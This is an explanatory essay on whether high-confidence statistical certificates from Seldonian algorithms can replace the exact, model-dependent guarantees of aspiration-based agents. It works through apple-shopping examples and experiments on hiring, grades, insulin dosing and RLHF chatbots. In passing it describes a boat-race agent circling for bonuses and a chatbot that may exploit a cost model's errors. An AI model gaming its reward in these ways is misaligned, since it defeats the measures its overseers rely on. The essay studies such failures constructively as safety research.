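# Can high-confidence statistical guarantees stand in for the exact guarantees of aspiration-based agents?

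## What do aspiration methods guarantee, and on what condition?

An aspiration-based agent is a decision-making program that tries to bring the expected value of some measured quantity to a stated target or range, instead of maximizing it. Some algorithms for such agents are mathematically proven to hit the target exactly, provided that the agent's model of its environment correctly predicts the effects of its actions. Other machine learning methods, including Seldonian algorithms, high-confidence off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement, do not need a correct model, but their guarantees are not exact. They use recorded data to certify that a policy meets a constraint, with a small stated probability of error.

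Researchers in both branches describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An episode begins in an initial state and runs until the agent reaches a terminal state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which may include something the agent remembers, such as its current target.

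At each step, some quantity of interest changes, such as apples in the kitchen, euros spent, or degrees of warming. The sum of these changes over one episode is the return. Papers on aspirations call it the Total, because nothing in their setting implies that more of it is better. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The expected return is the probability-weighted average of these returns.

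Reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by trial and error, usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This can go badly when the return measures only a proxy for what the designer cares about. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) describes an agent in a boat race that learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of racing. SatisfIA, a research team that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, instead gives agents aspirations, which are ranges that a user wants certain variables to fall into. For example, a system that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, and would have no function to maximize.

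Aiming for a target average differs from satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. A satisficer searches its options until it finds one whose return exceeds some level. If a household asks for at least 21 apples a week, a satisficer may bring 2,000. As Dumas points out, a maximizer that always brings as many as it can also meets Simon's definition. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 21 must average 21 apples a week, and it fails if its average is either higher or lower. Bringing 15 apples one week and 27 the next would be acceptable, because only the average matters.

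### Which targets can an agent reach?

A small example illustrates most of the theory. A household robot starts the day at home and can walk to the market, take the bus there, or stay home. Walking always gets it to the market. The bus gets it there in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot comes home with no apples. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and then the episode ends. The return is the number of apples it brings home.

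A feasibility interval is the range of expected returns that policies can reach from a given state or after a given action. From the market, the interval is 3 to 6, so walking has the same interval. The bus has the interval 2 to 4, with each end two thirds of the market's, and staying in has only the value 0. From home, where the robot can still choose among all three, the interval is 0 to 6.

To compute them in general, write L(s) and H(s) for the lowest and highest expected return from state s, and L(s,a) and H(s,a) for the same quantities after action a in that state. Let P(s′|s,a) be the model's probability of the next state s′, and r(s,a,s′) the expected change in the measured quantity on the way there. Then

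L(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + L(s′)], with L(s) the smallest L(s,a) over all actions,

H(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + H(s′)], with H(s) the largest H(s,a) over all actions,

where the sums run over all possible next states. Both L and H are zero in terminal states, and the agent works backwards from there. These are the Bellman equations of ordinary dynamic programming, solved once for a maximizer and once for a minimizer.

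If the model is correct, some policy has expected return e exactly when e lies between L and H of the initial state. No policy has an expected return above H or below L. To achieve any e between them, the agent can toss a weighted coin once, at the start. With probability p = (e − L)/(H − L) it follows the maximizing policy for the whole episode, and otherwise the minimizing one. For a target of 2.5 apples, the robot fetches six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stays in.

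So an exact guarantee is easy to achieve, but it is worth little by itself. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet it by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect with exactly the right probabilities. Randomizing again at every step does not help much. Some fixed probability would give the right average, but it is unclear how to find it in practice, and the agent would still take an extreme action each time.

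### Decision Algorithm 1

The SatisfIA team's basic planning procedure, Decision Algorithm 1, keeps the exact average and avoids extreme actions where it can. It carries the target along through the episode and adjusts it after every move. Suppose the agent is in state s with a feasible aspiration e(s). It then does the following:

1. For each action a, set an action-aspiration e(s,a): the point in that action's feasibility interval nearest to e(s).
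2. Pick two candidate actions, a⁻ with an action-aspiration at or below e(s), and a⁺ with one at or above it. Such a pair always exists when e(s) is feasible.
3. Take a⁺ with probability p = [e(s) − e(s,a⁻)] / [e(s,a⁺) − e(s,a⁻)], and otherwise a⁻. If the two action-aspirations coincide, any p will do.
4. Observe the next state s′, and compute where the chosen action's aspiration lay within its interval: λ = [e(s,a) − L(s,a)] / [H(s,a) − L(s,a)].
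5. Put the new aspiration at the same relative position in the next state's interval: e(s′) = L(s′) + λ · [H(s′) − L(s′)].

Take a robot with a target of 2.5 apples. The target lies within the bus's interval of 2 to 4, so the bus's action-aspiration is 2.5. Walking brings at least 3 apples, so its action-aspiration is 3, and the one for staying in is 0. Suppose the robot picks staying in and the bus as its candidates. The bus matches the target by itself, so p = 1 and the robot takes the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, λ = 1/4. If the bus arrives, the new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, the day is over and the aspiration is 0.

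At the market, the robot must now average 3.75 with packs of three, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. The target has risen from 2.5 to 3.75 because purchases on days with a market have to make up for the days without one, and 2/3 of 3.75 is 2.5.

The robot could equally have chosen between staying in and walking. Then p = 2.5/3 = 5/6. After walking, its aspiration sits at the bottom of the interval, and it buys a single pack. All of these routes have the same average and very different spreads:

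| Way of aiming at 2.5 apples | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss between maximizer and minimizer | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Algorithm 1, staying in or walking | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Algorithm 1, taking the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The freedom in step 2 is the method's main attraction for safety. The proof works for any valid pair of candidates, so a designer can pick them at random, or prefer actions with small side effects or a low variance of the return, and the guarantee still holds. The designer can also replace the maximizer and the minimizer at the ends of the intervals with two milder policies, which makes extreme behaviour rarer and narrows the range of targets.

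### Where the correct model enters the proof

Algorithm 1 provably makes the expected return equal the aspiration if the model predicts transitions correctly and the initial aspiration lies in the initial state's feasibility interval. The basic version also assumes a finite environment without cycles, so the agent can never return to a state it has left. If the state includes the time, most returns to the same place count as new states and don't violate this assumption.

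The proof runs backwards from the end of the episode. In a terminal state the only feasible target is zero, and the agent meets it by doing nothing. Now suppose that the agent meets every feasible target from all later states. After action a in state s, its expected return is then

Σ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + e(s′)].

Insert the formula for e(s′) from step 5. Since λ is the same for all next states, it comes out of the sum, and the Bellman equations turn the rest into

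L(s,a) + λ · [H(s,a) − L(s,a)],

which is e(s,a) by the definition of λ. So the agent meets the aspiration of whichever action it takes. The probability p in step 3 makes the two action-aspirations average to e(s), and the argument moves back one step, until it reaches the initial state.

The condition does its work in the first of these formulas. The real environment draws the next state with its own probabilities, call them T(s′|s,a), while the agent computed L(s,a) and H(s,a) with the model's P. The proof replaces T with P. Where they differ, the expected return after that one action misses its aspiration by

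Σ [T(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] · [r(s,a,s′) + e(s′)],

even if everything afterwards goes to plan.

Suppose the bus arrives in time on half of the days, but the probability in the model is still 2/3. The robot takes the bus and aims for 3.75 apples whenever it arrives in time. Its expected return is 1.875 apples, a quarter below the target of 2.5. The formula gives the same difference: (1/2 − 2/3) · 3.75 = −0.625. If the bus always arrived in time, the robot would average 3.75 apples, 50% above the target.

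The algorithm does not detect the shortfall, because the robot meets its aspiration of 3.75 exactly at the market and the update never uses the amount received so far. The target was achievable. With the true probability, the bus has the interval 1.5 to 3 and the correct λ is 2/3, so the robot should have aimed for 5 apples at the market. A robot that had chosen between staying in and walking would still have averaged 2.5, because it never relied on the timetable. The damage therefore depends on which of the model's predictions the policy relies on, and the theorem has no term for the size of the model's error.

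### Several quantities at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to any number d of evaluation metrics. The return becomes a list of d numbers, and the aspiration becomes a convex set of acceptable expected returns, meaning that the set contains every mixture of any two of its points. For example, a shopper can use a few linear constraints to ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. An operator can also require one event to have a probability of at least α and another a probability of at most β, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

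The expected returns that policies can reach also form a convex set, but it may have very many corners. Dima and colleagues avoid computing it by picking d + 1 reference policies and working inside the simplex whose corners are these policies' expected returns. This simplex is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. With a single metric it is an interval, and the two reference policies are the maximizer and minimizer of Algorithm 1. With more metrics, the relative position λ becomes a map that sends each corner of the action's simplex to the matching corner of the next state's simplex.

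If the agent sent a whole aspiration set through that map, the average over the possible next states could fall outside the original set. The algorithm therefore maps only a central point, places a copy of the set around it, and shrinks the copy until it fits into the next simplex. To choose an action, the agent picks one candidate freely from all actions and adds d + 1 counterweights, one in the direction of each corner. It then solves a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to find probabilities that make the free candidate as likely as possible while keeping the mixture inside the aspiration set.

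If the user asks for an expected return anywhere between some level and the maximum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the shrinking can, as a side effect, leave the upper end of its aspiration below the maximum still possible in a later state, and from then on the agent can no longer simply maximize.

The guarantee is still exact. If the aspiration set overlaps the reference simplex at the start, the expected return lies in the aspiration set. This still requires a finite, acyclic environment with known transition probabilities. The computation needed to prepare an episode grows linearly with the number of possible transitions. The search for suitable reference policies is a heuristic with no proven bound on its running time, although experiments on random tree-shaped environments suggest that the number of rounds grows only linearly with d.

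### Learned values instead of a model

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent can learn the values it needs from experience. The aspiration work began with this approach. In 2023 Dumas, an intern under Heitzig, modified Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and corrects it after every observed step. In the deep version, called a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network produces the estimates.

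The simplest variant fixes a fraction λ for the whole episode. At each step, the agent picks actions so that their expected value lies that fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest estimate. When λ is below 1, this rules out maximizing, but it does not let the user specify the expected return. In one small example, the expected return is 20λ², so setting λ to one half gives a quarter of the maximum.

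To aim at a return directly, the agent has to pass a target from each step to the next. The crude way to do this, which Dumas calls a hard update, is to subtract each reward from the target. This fails even when the agent has perfect knowledge. If the target is 10, for example, the agent may be equally likely to receive 15 at once, which leaves an unreachable target of −5, or to collect exactly 10. Its average return is then 12.5. In the apple example, a robot using this rule would reach the market with its target still at 2.5 apples and buy one pack of three. It would average 2 apples, because it never makes up for the days when the bus fails.

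Rescaling, which Algorithm 1 uses, has no such flaw in theory. Dumas tested rescaling and the hard update in three environments: a slot-machine task with several arms and noisy payouts, a boat race on a grid, and an empty room where the only reward comes on reaching the goal. Each result is an average over ten learning runs, with a hundred evaluation episodes per run. The hard update was more stable. Dumas also tested blends of the two rules, scoring them by the gaps between requested and achieved returns for ten targets, and found that a small share of rescaling was crucial for good performance.

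The explanation is how accurate each method needs the estimates to be. An ordinary maximizing DQN behaves well as long as the best action has the highest estimate, even if all the estimates are far off. Rescaling computes a ratio of differences between estimates, so their values must be accurate. It uses separate estimates for the policy, the best next move and the worst next move, and each depends on the others while all are still wrong. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent underrated what it could achieve. The hard update relies on rewards the agent has already received, and an agent that has overshot can sometimes recover by collecting nothing more.

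A later variant, which learned the upper and lower values separately and derived everything else from them, supports this diagnosis. After 100,000 training steps, the policies behind the two bounds had settled, but the values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as the hard update in the slot-machine and boat tasks. The variant did poorly in the empty room, perhaps because it had learned the two values from different parts of the room. Dumas concluded that the method was too unstable to replace its maximizing counterpart. The team then turned to planning with a given model, which is why its theorems assume such a model.

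Dima and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could still approximate their reference policies, and that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest this is viable. They give no error bound for this approximation, and the form such a bound could take is a separate problem.

Most of the later deep-learning work on target returns comes from another line of research. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a network, trained on recorded episodes, that predicts the next action from past states, past actions and the return still wanted. After each step, the controller subtracts the reward just received from the return still wanted, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This is the same as Dumas's hard update. In the original tests, requested and achieved returns correlated strongly on every task and almost matched on some, such as the video game Pong. *Return-to-Go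 Is More Than a Number* (2026) treats such a model as ideally a family of policies, one for each target.

In practice, methods in this family can miss their targets. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) finds that the original network does not align actual returns with targets, and trains a model to make the expected absolute difference between them small. Minimizing that difference does not ensure a correct average. With a target of 2.5 apples, always walking and buying one pack has an absolute error of 0.5 every time but an expected return of 3, while the mixture of staying in and walking that averages 2.5 has a larger expected absolute error, 0.83. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) adds a verifier that selects among generated actions, and finds that achieved returns then follow requests more closely.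 It also identifies sparse data as a condition under which this kind of imitation can fail.

Chance also limits these methods. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they recover the best policy only when the environment is close to deterministic or the target matches what such a policy would achieve. In the bus example, some of the recorded trips that ended with six apples involved a bus that happened to arrive. A network that imitates those trips will sometimes take the bus to get six apples, and will average four when it does. The evidence for the target-conditioned systems described here is measured agreement on benchmark tasks, which is useful, but a user can't infer from it how far a new policy may be from its target.

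### What a confidence bound is

There is a way to check the robot that needs neither a model nor accurate value estimates: let it shop many times and count the apples. The average count will be close to the true expected return, and a concentration inequality states how close. The best-known one is due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who published it in 1963. Let X̄ be the average return of n independent episodes under one fixed policy, let every return lie between a and b, and let μ be the true expected return. Then for any t > 0, the probability that X̄ exceeds μ by t or more is at most

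exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

Set this expression equal to a small number δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A symmetric upper bound also holds. A two-sided interval for μ requires splitting δ equally between the two bounds, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 6, and the robot averages 1.89 apples over 100 trips. With δ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 1.08 to 2.70, so we cannot rule out that the robot is meeting its target of 2.5. After 1,000 trips with the same average, the interval runs from about 1.63 to 2.15, which excludes the target. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trips. Cutting δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens the margin in the one-sided bound by only about 60 per cent.

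A certificate is a statement of this sort, derived from data by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. The probability is over the random draw of the data. If a thousand households each collected 100 trips and computed the interval above, we would expect at most about fifty of the intervals to miss the true value. Once a particular household has its numbers, its interval either contains μ or does not, and δ is not the probability that this household's robot is off target. Assigning that probability would require a prior belief about the robot, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use.

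δ is the probability that the bound fails, not the probability of a bad outcome on a given day. A robot that takes the bus can meet its target of 2.5 exactly on average and still come home with nothing one time in three. δ also doesn't limit how large the error is when the bound fails.

Nobody has to know how often the bus arrives to use the inequality, but the episodes must be independent and come from the same environment, the range from a to b must be right, and the household must have fixed the policy before looking at the data. If the household tries twenty policies on twenty batches of trips and keeps the one with the best average, the chance that at least one of the twenty bounds fails can be far above δ.

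## What does a Seldonian algorithm promise, and how does it keep the promise?

A household that tries many policies and keeps the best-looking one breaks the conditions of Hoeffding's inequality, and learning algorithms do the same. Seldonian algorithms also search through many policies, but they return either a policy with a valid certificate or no policy at all. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed them as a general framework for machine learning in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), and named them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The framework covers predictors as well as agents, so its general term for what an algorithm returns is a "solution", written θ. For an agent, a solution is a policy.

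### A constraint on the algorithm

The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and a probability δ. Write D for the data, a for the learning algorithm, and a(D) for the solution that the algorithm returns. The algorithm is Seldonian if

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose a household wants the cheapest shopping policy that brings home at least two apples per trip on average. Then g(θ) = 2 − μ(θ), where μ(θ) is the true expected return of policy θ. The user doesn't have to know μ(θ) for any policy.

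The data are the only source of randomness in this formula so, as with the confidence interval for the robot, δ is not the probability that one particular policy is unsafe. Thomas and colleagues note that if the algorithm could choose freely among all policies whose confidence bounds look good, the chance of an unsafe result could be as high as δ times the number of policies. With twenty policies and δ = 0.05, it could reach 100%. They therefore place the constraint on the whole algorithm, including its search.

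The limit δ applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no policy. If every available policy falls short of two apples, every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe, but the constraint still holds as long as the algorithm returns a policy with probability at most δ. The unsafe share of returned policies can therefore exceed δ, especially if the algorithm rarely returns one.

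The function g can refer to a probability. For a program that classifies tumours, a user could set g so that it is at most zero exactly when the program misses no more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The 0.1% is then a miss rate on patients, while δ limits how often the learning algorithm would produce a program that misses more. Neither number can sensibly be zero in most applications. An algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, an overview of the work by the same researchers.

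### The designer's burden

In the usual approach, a designer writes an algorithm that maximizes some objective, and the user is responsible for preventing bad behaviour. The user can restrict the set of allowed solutions or subtract a penalty from the objective. Restricting the set requires knowing which solutions are safe, and no one can tell from a neural network's weights whether the robot it controls will injure somebody. If the user chooses a penalty instead, they have to decide how heavily to weight it.

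Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented hiring example. Applicants come from two equally large groups, whose aptitudes average 1 and −1, with a variance of 1 within each group. An applicant's résumé score x is their aptitude plus random noise with a variance of 1. The most accurate straight-line prediction of aptitude is (2/3)x. The first group's average score is 1, so its average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. The second group's average prediction is 1/3 too high. The average errors therefore differ by 0.67, even with unlimited, unbiased data and although the predictor isn't given applicants' group membership.

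Penalizing the gap can shrink it. To bring its average size down to 0.1, the user would need a penalty weight of about 4.9, but finding this number took large amounts of simulated data that a real user would not have. Even with that weight, a small sample can produce a predictor with a much larger gap. A limit of 0.1 on the gap, however, is in units of aptitude, and the user can choose it before seeing any data.

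A Seldonian algorithm lets the user specify such limits directly. The user defines g, for example by giving a formula for an unbiased estimate of g from data, or by scoring recorded episodes by how badly they went. The designer must make the algorithm satisfy the constraint for every g it accepts. The user has to recognize bad behaviour but doesn't have to know what causes it. The framework doesn't protect against harms the user never thought of.

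Ideally, the designer would also find the algorithm with the best expected performance among those that satisfy the constraint. This is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues require only the constraint and treat performance as something to improve where possible.

### The algorithm

Most Seldonian algorithms follow the same four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Using only D₁, search for a candidate θ_c that performs well on the objective and is likely to pass the coming test.
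3. Using only D₂, run the safety test: compute an upper bound U that is at least g(θ_c) with probability 1 − δ.
4. If U ≤ 0, return θ_c. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

This satisfies the constraint because the algorithm fails only if it returns a candidate with g(θ_c) > 0, and it returns a candidate only if U ≤ 0. A failure therefore requires g(θ_c) > U, which means the upper bound was wrong, and this happens with probability at most δ. The δ limit holds however bad the search in step 2 is, though a bad search can make the algorithm useless.

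Suppose the household uses 200 trips to try out policies and 800 to test the candidate. With returns between 0 and 6 apples and δ = 0.05, the margin in Hoeffding's one-sided bound is about 0.26 apples, so the candidate must average at least 2.26 apples in the test to count as bringing two.

Step 2 therefore has to anticipate the test. The cheapest policy that meets the requirement will often average almost exactly two apples, and such a policy passes with probability little more than δ at best. So the search predicts each policy's bound, given the number of trips in D₂, and looks for the cheapest policy whose predicted bound meets the requirement. The prediction uses the same data as the search, so it tends to be too optimistic. In versions based on Student's t test, Thomas and colleagues double the predicted margin to compensate.

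"No solution found" can mean that there are too few data, that δ is too small, or that the user has asked for something impossible. This output counts as safe under the guarantee, which makes sense if there is an existing policy to keep using. But an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" is then also Seldonian, so evaluating a Seldonian algorithm also requires knowing how often it returns a solution and how good its solutions are.

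*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained. A user could still run the safety test on such a model, since the proof does not depend on where the candidate comes from, but the test could only accept or reject the model, not make it safer.

### Why the candidate needs fresh data

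A policy picked for doing well on some data looks better on those data than it really is. Suppose the household tries twenty policies on 100 trips each, and each policy has a true average of 2.5 apples per trip, with the same spread as the bus route in the earlier table. The twenty observed averages will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 apples, and the highest will typically be close to 2.9. If the household uses the policy with the highest average for another 100 trips, the expected average is 2.5.

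The same effect undermines a confidence bound. If twenty policies all fall just short of the requirement, and each is tested on its own batch of trips with a bound that fails exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the household fixes its candidate before looking at D₂, only one bound can fail, and the chance that it does is 5%, however many policies the search on D₁ compared.

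When the number of policies is small, the household can test all twenty on the same data instead of splitting it, with an error probability of δ/20 for each test. The probability that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is δ. This method, called a union bound, widens Hoeffding's margin by about 40% in this case. It does not work directly for neural networks, because their weights can take a practically unlimited number of values.

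Splitting the data also leaves fewer trips for finding the candidate, because the search cannot use those in D₂. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use only 20% of the data for the search and keep 80% for the test.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of returns within the stated range. To cover the worst case, it has to be wide. Student's t test, which William Gosset published under the name "Student" in 1908, uses the observed spread instead. If Z̄ is the average of m measurements of g and σ is their standard deviation, the upper bound is

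U = Z̄ + t · σ/√m,

where t depends on δ and m and is about 1.66 for δ = 0.05 and m = 100. For 100 trips with the spread of the bus route, the margin is about 0.34 apples, compared with 0.73 for Hoeffding's inequality.

The t test is exact only if the measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For large samples it is usually a good approximation, because averages of many independent measurements tend towards that curve. But it can be badly wrong when disasters are rare. If a disaster happens in one episode out of a thousand, a sample of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. The observed spread is then too small, which makes the margin too small.

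Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. Such an algorithm limits its error probability to δ only approximately. They also warn designers against relabeling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed data.

In the hiring example, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap and δ = 0.05, the algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed data on about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not. The version with the t test needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials, the Hoeffding version never returned a predictor that broke the limit, and the t-test version did so less often than the permitted 5%.

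### Predicting grades

In their first experiment with real data, Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4. The user required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. The constraint limits the gap in both directions, so the algorithm needs two bounds, each with an error probability of δ/2.

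Three standard methods, linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had a gap of 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. When linear regression included a penalty on the gap, the gap was still 0.26 with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 0.04 with a weight of 1.

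The algorithm returned a solution every time. However, Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade after training on all the others, so any two of the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. The experiment shows that the method removes most of the gap in a real dataset, but it provides little evidence about how often the method would fail on independent datasets.

A second experiment is more informative about that. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. For each definition and each size of training set, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training sets and tested the resulting classifiers on other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms stayed below the permitted failure rate of 5% throughout. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded that rate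 under at least one definition. On small training sets, they often exceeded it even under definitions they were designed for. When data were scarce, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned no solution or a less accurate one.

### Dosing insulin

The next experiment is closer to the household robot, because it involves a policy. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. A simple dosing rule is

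dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that have to suit the individual patient. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing. They assumed that a physician had proposed a range for each number, and that on each day the patient used a random pair from these ranges. The ranges included settings that often cause low blood sugar.

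The algorithm could narrow the ranges in 27 ways, each covering a quarter of the original area. Its objective penalized any deviation from the target, with deviations below it counting twice as much as equally large ones above it. The constraint was that a separate measure of low blood sugar must be no worse on average than under the physician's original ranges, with δ = 0.05.

Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm did not split the data. It tested them all on the same records, using a union bound that covered the 27 candidates and the estimate for the original ranges, so each bound had an error probability of 0.05/28. It used importance weighting to estimate each candidate's performance from days when the patient followed the original policy. This was easy here because every pair of settings was equally likely, so the weighting amounts to averaging over the days, about one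 in four, whose settings fell within the candidate's ranges. A rough model of the patient helped to reduce the noise. The bounds came from the t test, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on one simulated patient and compared the algorithm with a standard method, which used the same estimates but had no constraint:

| | Standard method | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
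|---|---|---|
| Policies that worsened low blood sugar | Often with little data; under 5% of trials from about 75 days | None in 200 trials |
| First new policy | Immediately | After about one month of data |
| New policy in every trial | Always | After five to six months of data |

The absence of failures in 200 trials is strong evidence that the failure rate for this patient is below 5%, because a 5% rate would almost certainly have produced at least one. In further runs with ten simulated adults and four different constraints, the failure rate also stayed well below 5%.

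The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at around 75 days, which is also when the standard method became reasonably safe. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside in this case. From then on, both methods were acceptable by the 5% standard. But a user of the standard method would not know when it had become safe enough, since finding out takes hundreds of simulated trials.

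In this experiment, the algorithm also enforced only the constraint it was given. The new policies reduced low blood sugar but slightly increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not mention. When Thomas and colleagues instead prohibited an increase in that time, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. They checked all 27 candidates and confirmed that this was correct, because each one either broke the new constraint or did worse on the objective.

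### Language models and a learned measure of harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also trains a cost model to score how harmful an answer is. It maximizes helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost below a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot's average cost will be below that threshold.

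Chittepu and colleagues add this guarantee with a method called HC-RLHF. Their constraint is

E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is a random prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, C is the cost model's score and τ is the threshold. During training, the method adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average, so that the chatbot is likely to pass the later test. The finished chatbot then answers prompts held back from its training, and a t test gives an upper bound on its average cost. This needs no importance weighting, because the chatbot can answer test prompts itself without anyone acting on the answers. A new insulin policy can't be tried out so freely.

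The experiments used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues trained the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 chatbots passed the safety test and met the threshold on a large separate set of prompts. This is consistent with the guarantee but supports it only modestly. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would still happen about 4% of the time, even if the trials were fully independent.

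They also compared the two methods on LLaMA3.2-3B at five thresholds, with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 test prompts and one run per threshold. Both methods met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. In a further comparison on 100 prompts, another language model judged the HC-RLHF answers more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. So the stricter constraint did not seem to make the chatbot less helpful.

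The certificate covers only the average score from the cost model, and does not test whether the cost model is accurate. The average can be below the threshold even when some answers are very harmful, if enough others have very low costs. The cost model can also be wrong, and the chatbot may learn to exploit its mistakes during training. Testing on fresh prompts does not reveal this, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. Splitting the data removes the bias from choosing a chatbot that was lucky with its prompts, but it does not correct for choosing one that benefits from the cost model's errors.

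The threshold of zero is also less meaningful than it looks. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, using the formula

Pr(y⁺ is judged more harmful than y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)])).

Only the difference between two costs appears here. If we added 5 to every cost, the model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a chatbot with an average cost of −3 would then fail the test. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so the human judgements do not determine where zero lies.

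The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test and that the average cost follows a normal distribution. HC-RLHF is therefore quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t test, but this would require knowing the range of the costs.

### Working with unfamiliar teammates

The second recent application is again to agents that act over many steps. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that has to cooperate with others it cannot control or coordinate with in advance, such as a warehouse robot among robots from other manufacturers. Their algorithm takes recorded episodes, a set of candidate policies and a list of policies the teammates might be following. It picks the candidate with the highest estimated return among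 those it can certify.

Like the insulin algorithm, it tests every candidate, here with an error probability of δ divided by the number of candidates. It splits the data for a different purpose, using one part to estimate how the environment works and which policies on the list best match the teammates' behaviour, and the other to compute the bounds. The estimated model only reduces the noise, so if it is wrong, the bounds become wider but remain valid, provided that the probabilities with which the agent chose its recorded actions are known. For the aspiration-based agent, by contrast, an error in its model's bus timetable directly shifts the expected return.

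Zorzi and colleagues compared the t test with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed spread but doesn't assume a normal distribution. They tested both in three environments:

- In Chain World, three agents advance along a chain of ten states only if they all choose the same action. The constraint was a minimum level of agreement, with δ = 0.15. A method without a safety test chose an unsafe policy in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the amount of data, while the Seldonian method never did. With the t test, it returned a policy about a quarter of the time after only 20 episodes.
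- In a version of blackjack with two cooperating players, the constraint was again on agreement, with δ = 0.05. The method needed at least 5,000 episodes to start returning policies regularly. On very small datasets, the t test occasionally approved an unsafe policy, but the Bernstein bound did not.
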